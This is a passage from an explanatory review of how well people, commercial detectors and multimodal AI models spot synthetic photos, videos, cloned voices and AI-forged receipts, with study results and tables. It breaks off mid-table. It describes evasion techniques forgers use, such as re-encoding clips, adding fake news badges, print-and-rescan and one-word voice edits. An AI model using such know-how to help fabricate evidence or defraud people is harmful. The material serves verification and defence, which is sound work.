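| Gemini | multimodal model | 51.9% | 1 of 21 | 0.700 |
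| Claude Opus 4.8 | multimodal model | 35.4% | 0 of 21 | 0.791 |
| GLM-5.2 | multimodal model | 89.9% | 21 of 21 | 0.470 |
| DRCT | open-source | 35.4% | 2 of 21 | 0.866 |

TruthScan and Hive ranked the pictures well, as their AUCs show, but missed about two-thirds of the fabrications because their cut-offs were too high for this set. A buyer can often correct this by running the service on pictures of known origin and choosing a new cut-off from the results. GLM-5.2 has a worse problem, because it flagged every genuine picture as fabricated. It classified 71% of the pictures correctly, while a tool that called everything fabricated would have scored 79%.

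With only 21 genuine pictures, the false-alarm rates are very uncertain. A service that flagged none of them could still wrongly flag about 13% of genuine pictures in general. Neural Defend's results imply that it is about 7 times as likely to flag a fabricated picture as a genuine one, so if 1 picture in 100 were fabricated, only about 1 flag in 15 would be right.

### Asking a multimodal model

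Many people will check a picture with a general AI model instead of buying a detector. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B on all 1,400 pictures. None of the four classified any of the 200 genuine photographs as synthetic, but they missed most of the synthetic pictures from the better generators (see table).

| Generator | Caught by people | Caught by the four models on average |
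|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |

A "synthetic" verdict from one of these models is therefore good reason to look into a picture, but a "real" verdict is very weak evidence that the picture is genuine, because the models were almost as likely to answer "real" for a picture from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as for a genuine photograph.

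A model that makes no errors on 200 genuine photographs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, if only 1 photograph in 100 were fabricated, up to three-quarters of the flags could be wrong. Some models also raised false alarms in Deshmukh's test, where Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 21 genuine pictures and OpenAI's GPT model wrongly flagged two.

The models' stated confidence was misleading. Gemini 3 Pro was right 91% of the time when it rated its confidence 6 out of 7, but only 51% of the time when it rated it 7. Yet when Tan and colleagues combined each verdict and its confidence rating into a single score, three of the four models separated real from synthetic pictures better than people did. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for people. This suggests that the models' threshold for calling a picture synthetic was too high. An insurer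 with a hundred claim photographs might do better by having a model score how suspicious each one is, then inspecting the highest-scoring ones, than by asking the model whether each one is real.

### Why people and models made different mistakes

People and models relied on different evidence. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, but all four models called it real with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural textures and lighting. About one in five of the reasons people wrote appealed to intuition, and a similar share to everyday experience. The models almost never cited either. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its explanations were generic, for example that there were no visible AI artefacts.

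The four models tended to be right and wrong about the same pictures. Correlations between models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and individual models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures. If their errors had been independent, they would have all missed about 10%.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. All four caught nearly every picture from Qwen-Image-Plus and few from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so differences between the generators would have produced much of the agreement even if the models had nothing else in common. The low correlation with people is also partly noise, because each picture received only two or three human verdicts on average. Still, the models all seem biased against calling a picture synthetic. Tan and colleagues suggest this may come from training that penalises a model for confidently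 calling a real image fake.

A verifier who has used one model therefore gains less from a second model's opinion than from a person's. On 18.8% of pictures, people were right when most models were wrong, and on 10.4% the models were right when most people were wrong. Both were wrong on 15.2%, and inspection of any kind would probably not have settled those.

### Still faces and moving faces

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with software on both still and moving faces. In the first of two experiments, which Science News reported, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, a face generator released in 2020. The students' average AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They judged 67% of the genuine faces and 69% of the generated ones to be real, and neither analytical thinking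 nor internet skills predicted who did better.

A detector using learned features was right 97% of the time on both kinds of face, and one using frequency analysis was right 79% of the time. The 97% is a poor guide to how such a detector would do on current pictures, because the network appears to be CNNDetect, which caught 1.2% of the synthetic pictures in SLED-1400. Its developers trained it on pictures from an older family of generators that includes StyleGAN2.

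In the second experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking to a camera. In half of the clips, software had altered or swapped the face. The clips came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection published in 2020. About half of the students heard the sound. Students recognised 75% of the genuine clips and 50% of the fabricated ones, and were right 63% of the time overall. The two detectors were right 49% and 39% of the time. The better one, FaceForensics, wrongly flagged 86% of the genuine clips.

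Students who thought more analytically, were in a less positive mood and used technology more did slightly better on video. All the measured traits together, including age and gender, explained only about 10% of the differences between students.

Software did better than people on the stills and worse on the video, but the two experiments differed in more than motion. The still faces were entirely generated, and the researchers had removed those with visible faults. The clips were genuine recordings with faces altered by methods that were already several years old. In the video experiment, the researchers also avoided detectors trained on the same collection of clips, because they wanted to test performance on unfamiliar material. That experiment therefore shows that people beat older detectors, which had not been adapted to the clips, on older face swaps.

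### What motion, lips and sound add

Unlike a photograph, a video has to stay consistent from frame to frame. A verifier can play a clip at normal speed and then step through the moments that are hardest to fabricate, such as a head turning, a hand crossing a face, or an object passing behind another and reappearing. Signs of fabrication include a jaw that flickers at the edge, a logo that changes shape, and a person in the background who disappears. Viewers may miss these signs unless they look for them. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people and found no difference in how they looked at real and generated clips.

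Checkers can compare a speaker's lips with the words. Sounds such as "p", "b" and "m" require closed lips, so an open mouth during "b" suggests that someone has changed the speech or the picture. This works better against crude forgeries than against good ones. In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026), ten people caught about 87% of clips in which someone had simply spliced in other audio, but only 35% to 37% of clips in which Wav2Lip, a tool from 2020, had redrawn the mouth to match. A detector designed to compare lip movement with sound caught 93% to 95% of the Wav2Lip clips.

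Sound also has to match actions. *Omni-Judge* (2026), a study of generated clips with sound, describes a Sora 2 video with speech but no lip movement and a Veo 3 video with typing sounds but no moving hands. Viewers gave both generators low scores for matching sound to motion, although they thought the pictures followed the written instructions closely. A verifier should therefore always get a clip with its soundtrack. Groh's and Cooke's experiments also support this, since people did better on video with sound than without.

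### People and detectors on clips from current generators

Three studies have tested people on silent clips from current video generators. The table gives their results alongside Pehlivanoglu's, with overall accuracy calculated for an equal mix of genuine and fabricated clips.

| Study | Clips | Fabricated clips caught | Genuine clips accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | altered faces, about 2020 | 50% | 75% | 63% |
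| Xue and colleagues | everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | not given separately | not given separately | 62.5% |
| Shykula and colleagues | one person speaking, seven generators | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| Liang and colleagues | wars, disasters and other crises, nine generators | 60.3% | 71.9% | 66.1% |

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 US adults. On average, participants predicted their own scores accurately but overestimated their rank relative to others by about 13 percentile points. Their d′ was 0.66, about the same ability as in the SLED-1400 test of photographs, where the error rates imply a d′ of 0.76.

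Accuracy does not seem to have fallen since 2020, but these studies used different clips and viewers. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by showing the same group of about 118 students clips from current generators mixed with clips from two collections of older face swaps and animated faces. The students caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fabrications in the older collections but only 52.6% of the new ones, while accepting genuine clips at about the same rate in each set.

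Clips from some generators are much harder to spot than clips from others. Shykula's students caught 76.5% of clips from Grok Imagine but 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. They caught only 25.2% of clips that the generator LTX 2.3 had built from the first frame of a real video. The same students called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so they seem to have been unable to tell the LTX clips from real ones. In the earlier study by Sarfraz and colleagues, clips animated from a still with an earlier LTX model were the easiest to catch. The clips in the two studies also differed in subject, but the change suggests that advice about a particular technique can go out of date quickly.

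Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, had 20 reviewers judge thousands of crisis clips, all generated from the first frame of genuine footage. Reviewers identified as fake 45.1% of the clips made with Kling and 40.7% of those made with Seedance 2.0. For 633 of the clips, all five reviewers who saw the clip called it real.

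Detectors' performance has dropped more than people's. Some detectors score individual frames and average the results, while others also measure how the picture changes over time. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, including both kinds, all trained on an older collection of altered faces. One had an AUC of 0.943 on another collection of older fabrications but only 0.498 on the new clips. The best of the nine, GenD-PE, had an AUC of 0.697 and an equal error rate of 35.9%. At the cut-off where its two error rates are equal, it would therefore be right 64.1% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the students.

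People therefore beat most older detectors on silent clips, as they did in Pehlivanoglu's experiment, but they only match the best one. Newer training data can put software ahead. When the researchers trained GenD-PE on clips from a single current generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on Veo 3.1, Grok Imagine and Wan 2.6, none of which were in the training data. It stayed at 0.70 on Kling 3.0, and training on either of two other generators helped little or made the average worse. A buyer should ask which generators a video detector was trained on and when the developer last updated it.

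Detectors can also find traces that people can't see. On the LTX clips that the students could not distinguish from genuine footage, three of the nine detectors had AUCs of about 0.8. So running a detector can be worthwhile even when a clip looks genuine, as long as the verifier knows how well the detector performs on recent material.

Multimodal models offer limited help in checking video, and the clips that fool people can also be harder for the models. Liang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 61% of the time on a comparable mixture of genuine and generated clips, but only 55% of the time when the generated clips were the 633 that had fooled all five reviewers.

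### What sharing does to a video

Most doubtful videos reach a verifier through a social media platform or messaging app, which usually compresses them again. Liang and colleagues imitated this process and measured its effect on Skyra and BusterX++, two multimodal models trained specifically to detect generated video. Averaged over five versions of the test, the models caught 46.0% of the generated clips in their original form and 29.9% after re-encoding. They caught 7.9% when the re-encoded clips were also halved in width and height, and 14.0% when the re-encoded clips kept their size but had a fake news badge added. With all these changes and a lower frame rate, they caught 1.4%.

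The effect of the badge is particularly worrying because a forger can add one in seconds without changing the scene. Skyra's better scores also seem to have come largely from the time labels on frames rather than from the picture. When the researchers labelled frames by number instead, its accuracy on the clips that had fooled all the reviewers fell from between 72% and 75% to 54%. A high published score for a video detector therefore means little unless the test used re-encoded clips of the kind the verifier receives.

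The more genuine material a fake clip starts from, the harder it can be to catch. When Liang and colleagues gave one generator only a written description, detectors caught 70.5% of its clips. That fell to 42.7% when the generator also had a genuine first frame, and to 28.3% when it had both the first and last frames. Viewers in Sarfraz's study caught 49% of clips in which software had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and 32% of the historical ones.

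### Does sound restore the human advantage?

The tests on silent clips can't show whether sound helps people detect videos from current generators. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested close-up clips of cutting, tapping and similar actions with sound included. Ten people were right 87.5% of the time overall and 81.3% on clips from a version of Veo 3.1. Gemini 3 Pro, the best multimodal model tested, averaged 70.6%. The models detected fabricated clips better with sound.

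This result is the strongest sign that people keep an advantage when they can hear a clip, but it is weak evidence for someone checking a video of a politician or a witness. The panel was small, and the clips showed actions such as slicing food, where the sound of the knife has to match the cut very precisely. The published scores are also inconsistent. The panel's F1 score, which combines the share of fabrications caught with the share of flags that are right, is 70. On an evenly split set, a judge who was right 87.5% of the time would score at least 85. The 87.5% may be too high, or the set may not have been balanced.

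Live conversation seems to give people more clues that a video is fake. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), participants talked with AI avatars on screen, and 80.5% said afterwards that they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI. Several video detectors had low and uneven accuracy on the same avatars. The 80.5% figure may be too high, because the question revealed that the avatar was an AI.

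## Checking voice recordings

A voice message has no picture to compare with the sound, so a verifier has only the voice, the words and whatever else the microphone picked up. People in the studies of several media judged voices slightly more accurately than most other items, but they were judging whether a machine had made the recording. Someone who gets a message from a relative or a manager usually asks whether it sounds like that person, which a clone is designed to do.

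### How little speech a clone needs

A voice clone is synthetic speech in a particular person's voice. Software turns a sample of the person's speech into numbers that describe the voice, and a generator then speaks any text in that voice. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) puts the sample needed at a few seconds to a few minutes. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned each voice from the speaker's answers to two prompts. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, made each clone from a single recording, and the clips in their study averaged 11.6 seconds. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) repeats a claim that three seconds give an 85% match to the original, but a match score does not measure how many listeners the clone would fool. A voicemail greeting or a holiday video may well contain enough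 speech to clone a voice.

A short message favours the forger because it gives the listener little to examine. Five seconds of speech is about a dozen words, so many sounds occur once or not at all, and there is little room for hesitation or a change of mood. The forger also chooses the words. Narrowband telephone calls carry only sound between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the fine detail.

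Longer recordings are easier to judge, probably because they contain more natural speech. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, the median accuracy of 30 listeners was 56.7% on scripted clips, 76.7% on unscripted ones and 83.3% on clips that combined the two. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, which is impossible with a recorded message.

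### Recognising the speaker

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether both clips came from the same person. The clips in each pair contained different words, and nobody told the listeners that some voices were synthetic. The clips averaged 5.4 seconds, though a few were much longer.

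The median listener answered "same" every time when both clips were genuine recordings of one person, 83.3% of the time when one clip was a clone, and 11.1% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. The listeners could therefore usually tell people apart, but they usually failed to tell a person from a clone.

Tang and Groh found the same pattern with harder material. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, whose genuine clips came from interviews and podcasts. Listeners judged the speakers to be the same for 59% of pairs of a clone and its source, 69% of pairs of genuine recordings of one person, and 26% of pairs of different people. They matched genuine recordings of the same person less often than in Barrington's study, probably because a voice changes from one interview to the next.

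In both studies, listeners were only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a genuine recording as they were to accept a clone. A listener's statement that "it sounded just like her" is therefore almost no evidence against a clone, though it is reasonable evidence against a different human speaker.

People who know the speaker well may do better. Most of Tang and Groh's listeners could not name the speaker, and Barrington's heard strangers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people have robust mental representations of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that convinces strangers may not convince a partner or friend. But fake emergency calls usually target the people closest to the speaker, who may be too frightened to listen critically.

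### Hearing that a machine made it

Barrington's other 300 listeners judged single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices, so they were about 1.9 times as likely to label a clone AI-generated as they were a real voice.

People did slightly better in an earlier experiment that used an older speech generator. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people in English and Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time missed 27% of the fakes and mistook 32% of the genuine clips for fakes. Hearing five examples of fakes beforehand raised scores by about four points, and replaying a clip did not help. Averaging many people's answers helped far more, raising the AUC from about 0.74 to 0.95. An organisation with a doubtful recording could easily do the same by asking several colleagues to judge it separately.

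Mai and colleagues also trained detectors for comparison. Detectors trained on the same speakers and generator as the test clips had a perfect AUC of 1. Those trained on other data had an AUC of 0.25, which is worse than guessing, because they often scored genuine clips as more suspicious than fakes.

The largest recent listening test suggests that people doubt genuine voices more than they did in 2021. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged genuine clips and fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game from 2021, but accepted only 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the faults in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more suspicious.

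Players became worse at telling fake speech from genuine speech, as well as more suspicious. Their d′, which measures this ability, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. If they had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80% at the new false-alarm rate. Some of the change may come from the clips, since the 2026 game drew some of its genuine speech from a collection newer than the 2021 game. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use.

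### Getting the best copy and listening to it

As with a photograph, a verifier should first ask for the original file stored by the phone or voicemail system, along with any messages before and after it. A copy made by recording the message as it plays through a loudspeaker is a poor substitute, because it adds the echo of a second room and can hide traces of a voice generator or an edit.

The next step is to listen on headphones for places where the background changes. A room has its own hum and echo, which should continue under the speech and through the pauses. A hum that stops for one word, a breath cut in half or an echo that disappears mid-sentence suggests someone has joined two recordings. A spectrogram, which is a picture of how the energy at each pitch changes over time, can show a break that is hard to hear. Fading one recording into the other can hide the break, though, and phones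 that suppress noise can produce similar gaps in a genuine call.

Background noise alone is a poor guide to whether a voice is synthetic. Listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues mentioned it 79 times when explaining their answers, but the average noise level had no significant effect on their accuracy. A forger can add the sound of traffic or a crying child. Barrington and colleagues recommend focusing on the voice itself, and the most accurate fifth of their listeners relied more on speech pace and accent than the least accurate fifth did.

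### How audio detectors work

Most strong detectors have three parts. The first is a large network that developers have trained on unlabelled speech. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, describe one, XLS-R, trained on 436,000 hours of speech. The network turns each brief slice of a recording into a list of numbers. The second part combines these lists, giving more weight to the informative ones, and the third turns the result into a single score. Developers then train the whole system further on recordings labelled genuine or fake.

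These systems are nearly perfect in the laboratory. The usual test is ASVspoof 2019, a public collection of genuine and synthetic speech. Singh and colleagues cite an equal error rate of 0.22% on it. However, its fakes come from speech systems from 2018 or earlier. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested six detectors on a sample of the collection and found that all had AUCs above 0.978, so the test can no longer show which detector is better.

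Training on varied material makes detectors more robust. The Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector trained on 19 public collections, with noise, echo, compression or lost data packets added to about half of the clips. The detector's pooled equal error rate over 14 public test sets was 1.45%. Some of those sets share a source with its training data, so it would probably do worse on entirely new material.

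### Unfamiliar generators, phone lines and languages

The table shows how the equal error rate changes when recordings differ from those in the laboratory. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. "In-the-Wild" is a test set of real-world recordings of uneven quality.

| Detector | Change in conditions | Equal error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-SLS | laboratory speech to In-the-Wild | 0.24% | 7.46% |
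| AASIST | laboratory speech to In-the-Wild | 0.83% | 43.02% |
| XLS-R-SLS | In-the-Wild, after heavy MP3, AAC or Opus compression | 7.46% | 27.43% |
| XLS-R-SLS | In-the-Wild, after neural compression | 7.46% | 25.43% |
| Classifier using 36 sound measurements | clean speech to telephone and platform codecs | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| SPADE model trained on Chinese | Chinese to Japanese | 0.35% | 29.13% |

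The first four rows come from *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026), the fifth from *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026), and the last from *SPADE* (2026), whose models locate synthetic stretches within a recording. The Chinese-trained model did worst on Japanese and much better on most other languages, including English at 5.58%.

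Light compression does little harm to detection. The detector XLS-R-SLS had an error rate of 9.22% on In-the-Wild clips compressed to 96 kilobits per second, compared with 27.43% at 12 kilobits per second.

Neural compression uses one network to reduce speech to a compact code and another to rebuild it. Many speech generators use the same rebuilding step, so some developers train detectors on genuine speech that has been rebuilt this way and labelled as fake. These detectors tend to reject real recordings that have only been compressed. One had an equal error rate of 1.01% on a set of original recordings, but its average rate after neural compression was 51.2%. A genuine voice message could therefore fail such a test because the app that sent it had compressed it.

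Results also depend on the generator. In *RVCBench* (2026), the error rate of the detector AASIST was 0% on clones from one generator and 57% on clones from another. There is less evidence on noise and echo. In *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a contest they organised with more than 100,000 clips in six languages and regional varieties, altered by compression, noise and reverberation. They conclude that these conditions remain difficult.

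Commercial detectors have improved quickly. Podonos, which runs a public leaderboard, tests them on 4,524 short English clips, half of them generated by about 25 current speech systems, and keeps the answers private. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports the results from October. Its authors work for Neural Defend, whose detectors came first.

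| Detector | Fakes missed | Genuine clips flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 0.0% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.4% | 0.7% | about 140 |
| Hive | 30.5% | 2.4% | 29 |
| Pindrop | 3.7% | 6.2% | 16 |
| Reality Defender | 3.6% | 53.7% | 1.8 |
| AASIST (open-source) | 51.1% | 52.6% | 0.9 |

If 1 recording in 1,000 were fake, even the best detector in this test would raise about one false alarm for every fake it caught. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on two or three errors. Reality Defender did well on photographs in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues but flagged more than half of the genuine voices here, so a good score in one medium is weak evidence of accuracy in another. Podonos tested Reality Defender through an arrangement that has since been retired, and the product may have improved.

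The Podonos test is easier than most real cases in one respect, because its genuine clips come from three well-known public collections, mostly of people reading aloud, and some detectors may have trained on the same collections. Podonos has made telephone versions of the clips but had not published results for them by October. A bank choosing a detector for its phone lines should therefore test it on its own recorded calls.

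### When only a few words are synthetic

A forger can keep most of a genuine recording and replace one phrase, such as the amount in a spoken instruction to pay. The voice, the room and nearly all the speech are real, so a detector that gives the whole file one score may miss the change, just as image detectors miss a small scratch added to a photograph of a car.

*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on the detector that came first in the Podonos test, shows that performance falls steeply on a collection of altered recordings. A language model had rewritten part of each real transcript, and a speech system had spoken the new words in the original voice.

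| Share of the clip that is synthetic | Fakes caught |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97% |
| Half or more | 95.08% |
| 25% to 50% | 65.17% |
| 10% to 25% | 26.73% |
| Less than 10% | 4.00% |

The detector wrongly flagged none of 10,573 genuine recordings, so a flag was strong evidence of fabrication. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the detector can miss short edits. If someone changed "fifteen" to "fifty" in a 30-second message, the new word would take up about 2% of the recording, and the detector would almost certainly pass it. Other detectors did worse overall on the same collection, with equal error rates of at least 24.49%, compared with 5.61% for this one.

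Some tools instead score a recording slice by slice. *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports an error rate of 6.55% for individual slices on a laboratory collection. The chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the message. If each of 30 slices had an independent 6.55% chance of a false alarm, 87% of genuine messages would contain at least one. The true figure is lower because the errors cluster, and more than half of the recordings have none. A flagged slice is still best treated as a place to listen closely.

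*Can LLMs Help Localize Fake Words in Partially Fake Speech?* (2026) notes that edits usually replace words to change the meaning, so a verifier can start with the names, amounts, dates and negatives on which the dispute depends. Deleted words are even harder to detect, because cutting "not" from "I did not agree" leaves a join but no synthetic speech.

### Comparing with known recordings

The last step is to compare the doubtful recording with recordings known to be of the supposed speaker, matched as closely as possible in language, speaking style, microphone and date. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how stress, illness, fatigue and age change a voice. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, shifted between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the early 1970s.

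Forensic examiners once claimed far too much for such comparisons. In 1962 Lawrence Kersta reported identifying speakers correctly 99.65% of the time by comparing spectrograms, which he called voiceprints. Later tests under more realistic conditions found many more errors, and in 1979 the US National Research Council urged great caution. Some laboratories still use spectrograms, but Yang and colleagues favour a method that weighs two explanations against each other:

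likelihood ratio = probability of the observed similarity if the same person spoke ÷ probability of it if someone else from the relevant population spoke

This ratio compares the same speaker with a different speaker, whereas the earlier ratios for detectors compare a fabricated item with a genuine one. The examiner measures features such as pitch and vowel sounds, or uses software to score how alike the two voices are. The examiner also checks how common the shared features are, because a shared accent is weak evidence if half the town has it. Suppose a similarity score as high as the one observed occurs in 40% of same-speaker comparisons and 0.4% of comparisons between different people. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which is fairly strong support for the same speaker.

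A good clone undermines this result because the calculation doesn't include cloning as a possible explanation. If clones of the speaker reach the same score 35% of the time, compared with 40% for the real speaker, the likelihood ratio for the real speaker against a clone is 40 divided by 35, or about 1.1. The examiner's figure of 100 is still correct, but it only compares the real speaker with other people. A better clone brings the second ratio closer to 1, and measuring similarity more accurately can't help when the clone really is that similar.

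Automatic systems can identify the wrong person. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) describes a test against the voices of about 1,100 actors represented by an agency. The researchers cloned the voices of 65 actors outside the agency, and a general-purpose speaker-recognition system matched about half of the clones to an actor on its list. They also tested invented voices that copied nobody. When the system matched one of these to an actor, the match typically scored higher than an ordinary match between two genuine recordings of one person. A system adapted to actors' voices gave the invented voices lower scores.

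Speaker comparison can still expose an impersonator, a poor clone or a recording attributed to the wrong person. If the voice matches, a verifier needs other evidence that it is not a clone, such as the result from a detector tested on similar recordings, a watermark check, or telephone records that show who called. The quickest check is often to phone the supposed speaker on a number already known to be theirs.

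## Checking documents and screenshots

A receipt, invoice, bank statement or identity card gives an inspector less to examine than a photograph or a voice, but it can usually be checked in other ways. Its figures should agree with one another, its layout should match the standard one, and the shop, bank, employer or government office that issued it normally keeps a record of it. Screenshots of messages give an inspector just as little to examine, and often have no issuer who can help verify them.

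### Why inspection gives so little

Detectors of AI-generated images rely on fine detail, which most of a page lacks. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on 545 photographs of documents, 545 of ordinary scenes, and versions of both sets redrawn by the same generators. On average, the detectors' AUCs were about 0.07 lower on the documents. Most detectors also did better on crops full of text than on blank ones. One, DDA, caught 63% of the redrawn crops with dense text and 45% of those with none, with its cut-off set to pass 95% of genuine crops. Many detectors analyse only the centre of an image, which on a document may be blank, so a verifier should also run them on the part with the text.

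Forgers also change very little, often only about 1% of a page.

Printing and rescanning a page, or photographing it, hides any traces of editing by adding the same new noise to the altered figure and everything around it. *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images* (2021), an early study of AI document forgery, describes doing this deliberately, and notes that tools for detecting such copies became much less accurate when the printers and cameras differed from those in their training data. Even a reliable tool would be of limited use, because honest people print and scan documents all the time.

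Documents created on a computer don't even contain the noise that a camera leaves in a photo. Fu and colleagues used the generator Nano-Banana-2 to edit such files, then tested nine existing detectors on equal numbers of originals and edits. None was right more than 51.1% of the time.

### Changing one figure with AI

In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on the kind of small edit a fraudster would make. They changed one number, such as a price, date or telephone number, in each of 4,061 receipts and forms. Software chose a believable new value and cropped the area around the old one. An AI tool then drew the new value to match the neighbouring type, and software pasted only that field back into the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made about 90% of the edits and Ideogram v2 Edit made the rest. Each edit took under a second and cost about one cent.

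The median AI edit changed 0.92% of the pixels and left few of the traces that older forgeries do. Copying a digit from elsewhere on the page leaves two identical patches, and pasting one in from another file may leave a boundary between areas compressed differently. An AI tool instead draws new pixels that match the surrounding paper and ink.

The researchers tested TruFor, a general detector for altered images, DocTamper, a detector built for documents, and the multimodal model GPT-4o on 812 forgeries and their 812 originals. A follow-up study, *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), used forgeries made with the newer GPT-Image-2. Its results here are as reported in ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. The table gives AUCs.

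| Tool | Older test with conventional edits | AIForge-Doc | GPT-Image-2 forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 0.509 | not given |

TruFor's older test used photographs, so the switch to documents may explain part of its drop in performance. DocTamper's older test already used documents, which suggests that its drop came mostly from the new editing method.

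At its best cut-off, TruFor was right 73.1% of the time on AIForge-Doc. If its two error rates were equal at that point, it would be about 2.7 times as likely to flag a forgery as a genuine document. If 1 receipt in 100 were forged, a flagged receipt would then have about a 3% chance of being forged. TruFor's map of suspicious areas may be more useful than its overall score, because the map ranked altered pixels above unaltered ones about 92% of the time. A verifier can use the map to decide which figure to query.

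GPT-4o had little evidence for detecting a changed telephone number, because nothing else on a receipt would contradict it. But when the software changed a price, it raised or lowered the amount by at least 15% and left the other figures alone, so many of those receipts should no longer have added up. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether anyone had altered a number, but did not tell it to check the sums.

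People were right 50.1% of the time on the GPT-Image-2 forgeries. GPT-Image-2 itself classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine, and more detailed instructions made it less accurate by prompting false reasoning. A generator has no special ability to recognise its own work, so the tool that probably made a forgery is a poor way to check it.

Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DOCFORGE-BENCH*, found a different problem with cut-offs. They ran 14 detectors, without retraining, on eight collections of altered documents that included receipts and identity cards. The detectors often ranked altered pixels above genuine ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.76 or more, but at the standard cut-off they marked almost none of the altered pixels. Developers had set up the detectors for photographs in which 10% to 30% of the picture had changed, whereas in these documents only 0.27% to 4.17% had.

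Choosing a new cut-off from ten sample documents recovered 39% to 55% of the lost performance in the cases examined. This may not work against AI edits, because all eight collections predate them and a new cut-off cannot help a detector that ranks items no better than chance.

Retraining detectors on documents helps more. Fu and colleagues trained a detector on 46,000 photographed documents and software reconstructions of them. It averaged 85.3% accuracy across 17 test sets, compared with 70.2% for the best existing detector. However, on documents edited with Nano-Banana-2, its accuracy was only 60.6% for photographed documents and 50.0% for computer files.

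*AIForge-Doc* and *DOCFORGE-BENCH* share a corresponding author, who works at Scam.ai. The company sells document-fraud detection, so it benefits from evidence that people and free tools fail to detect forgeries. But Fu's team, at Baidu and several Chinese universities, also found that most existing detectors performed near chance on documents from the newest generators.

### Receipts that do not add up

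People and software are more likely to detect a receipt that a model has generated from scratch. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, another study from the group linked to Scam.ai, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write the text of receipts for 159 types of merchant. They then used OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-1 to turn each text into a picture of a paper receipt. They mixed the 935 resulting images with 300 genuine receipts and had five multimodal models check each one's appearance, arithmetic and facts, such as the address, and classify it as AI-generated or not.

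Thirty people rated the appearance of the same receipts from 1 to 5, typically in about 14 seconds. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as a verdict of "AI-generated".

| Judge | Generated receipts caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
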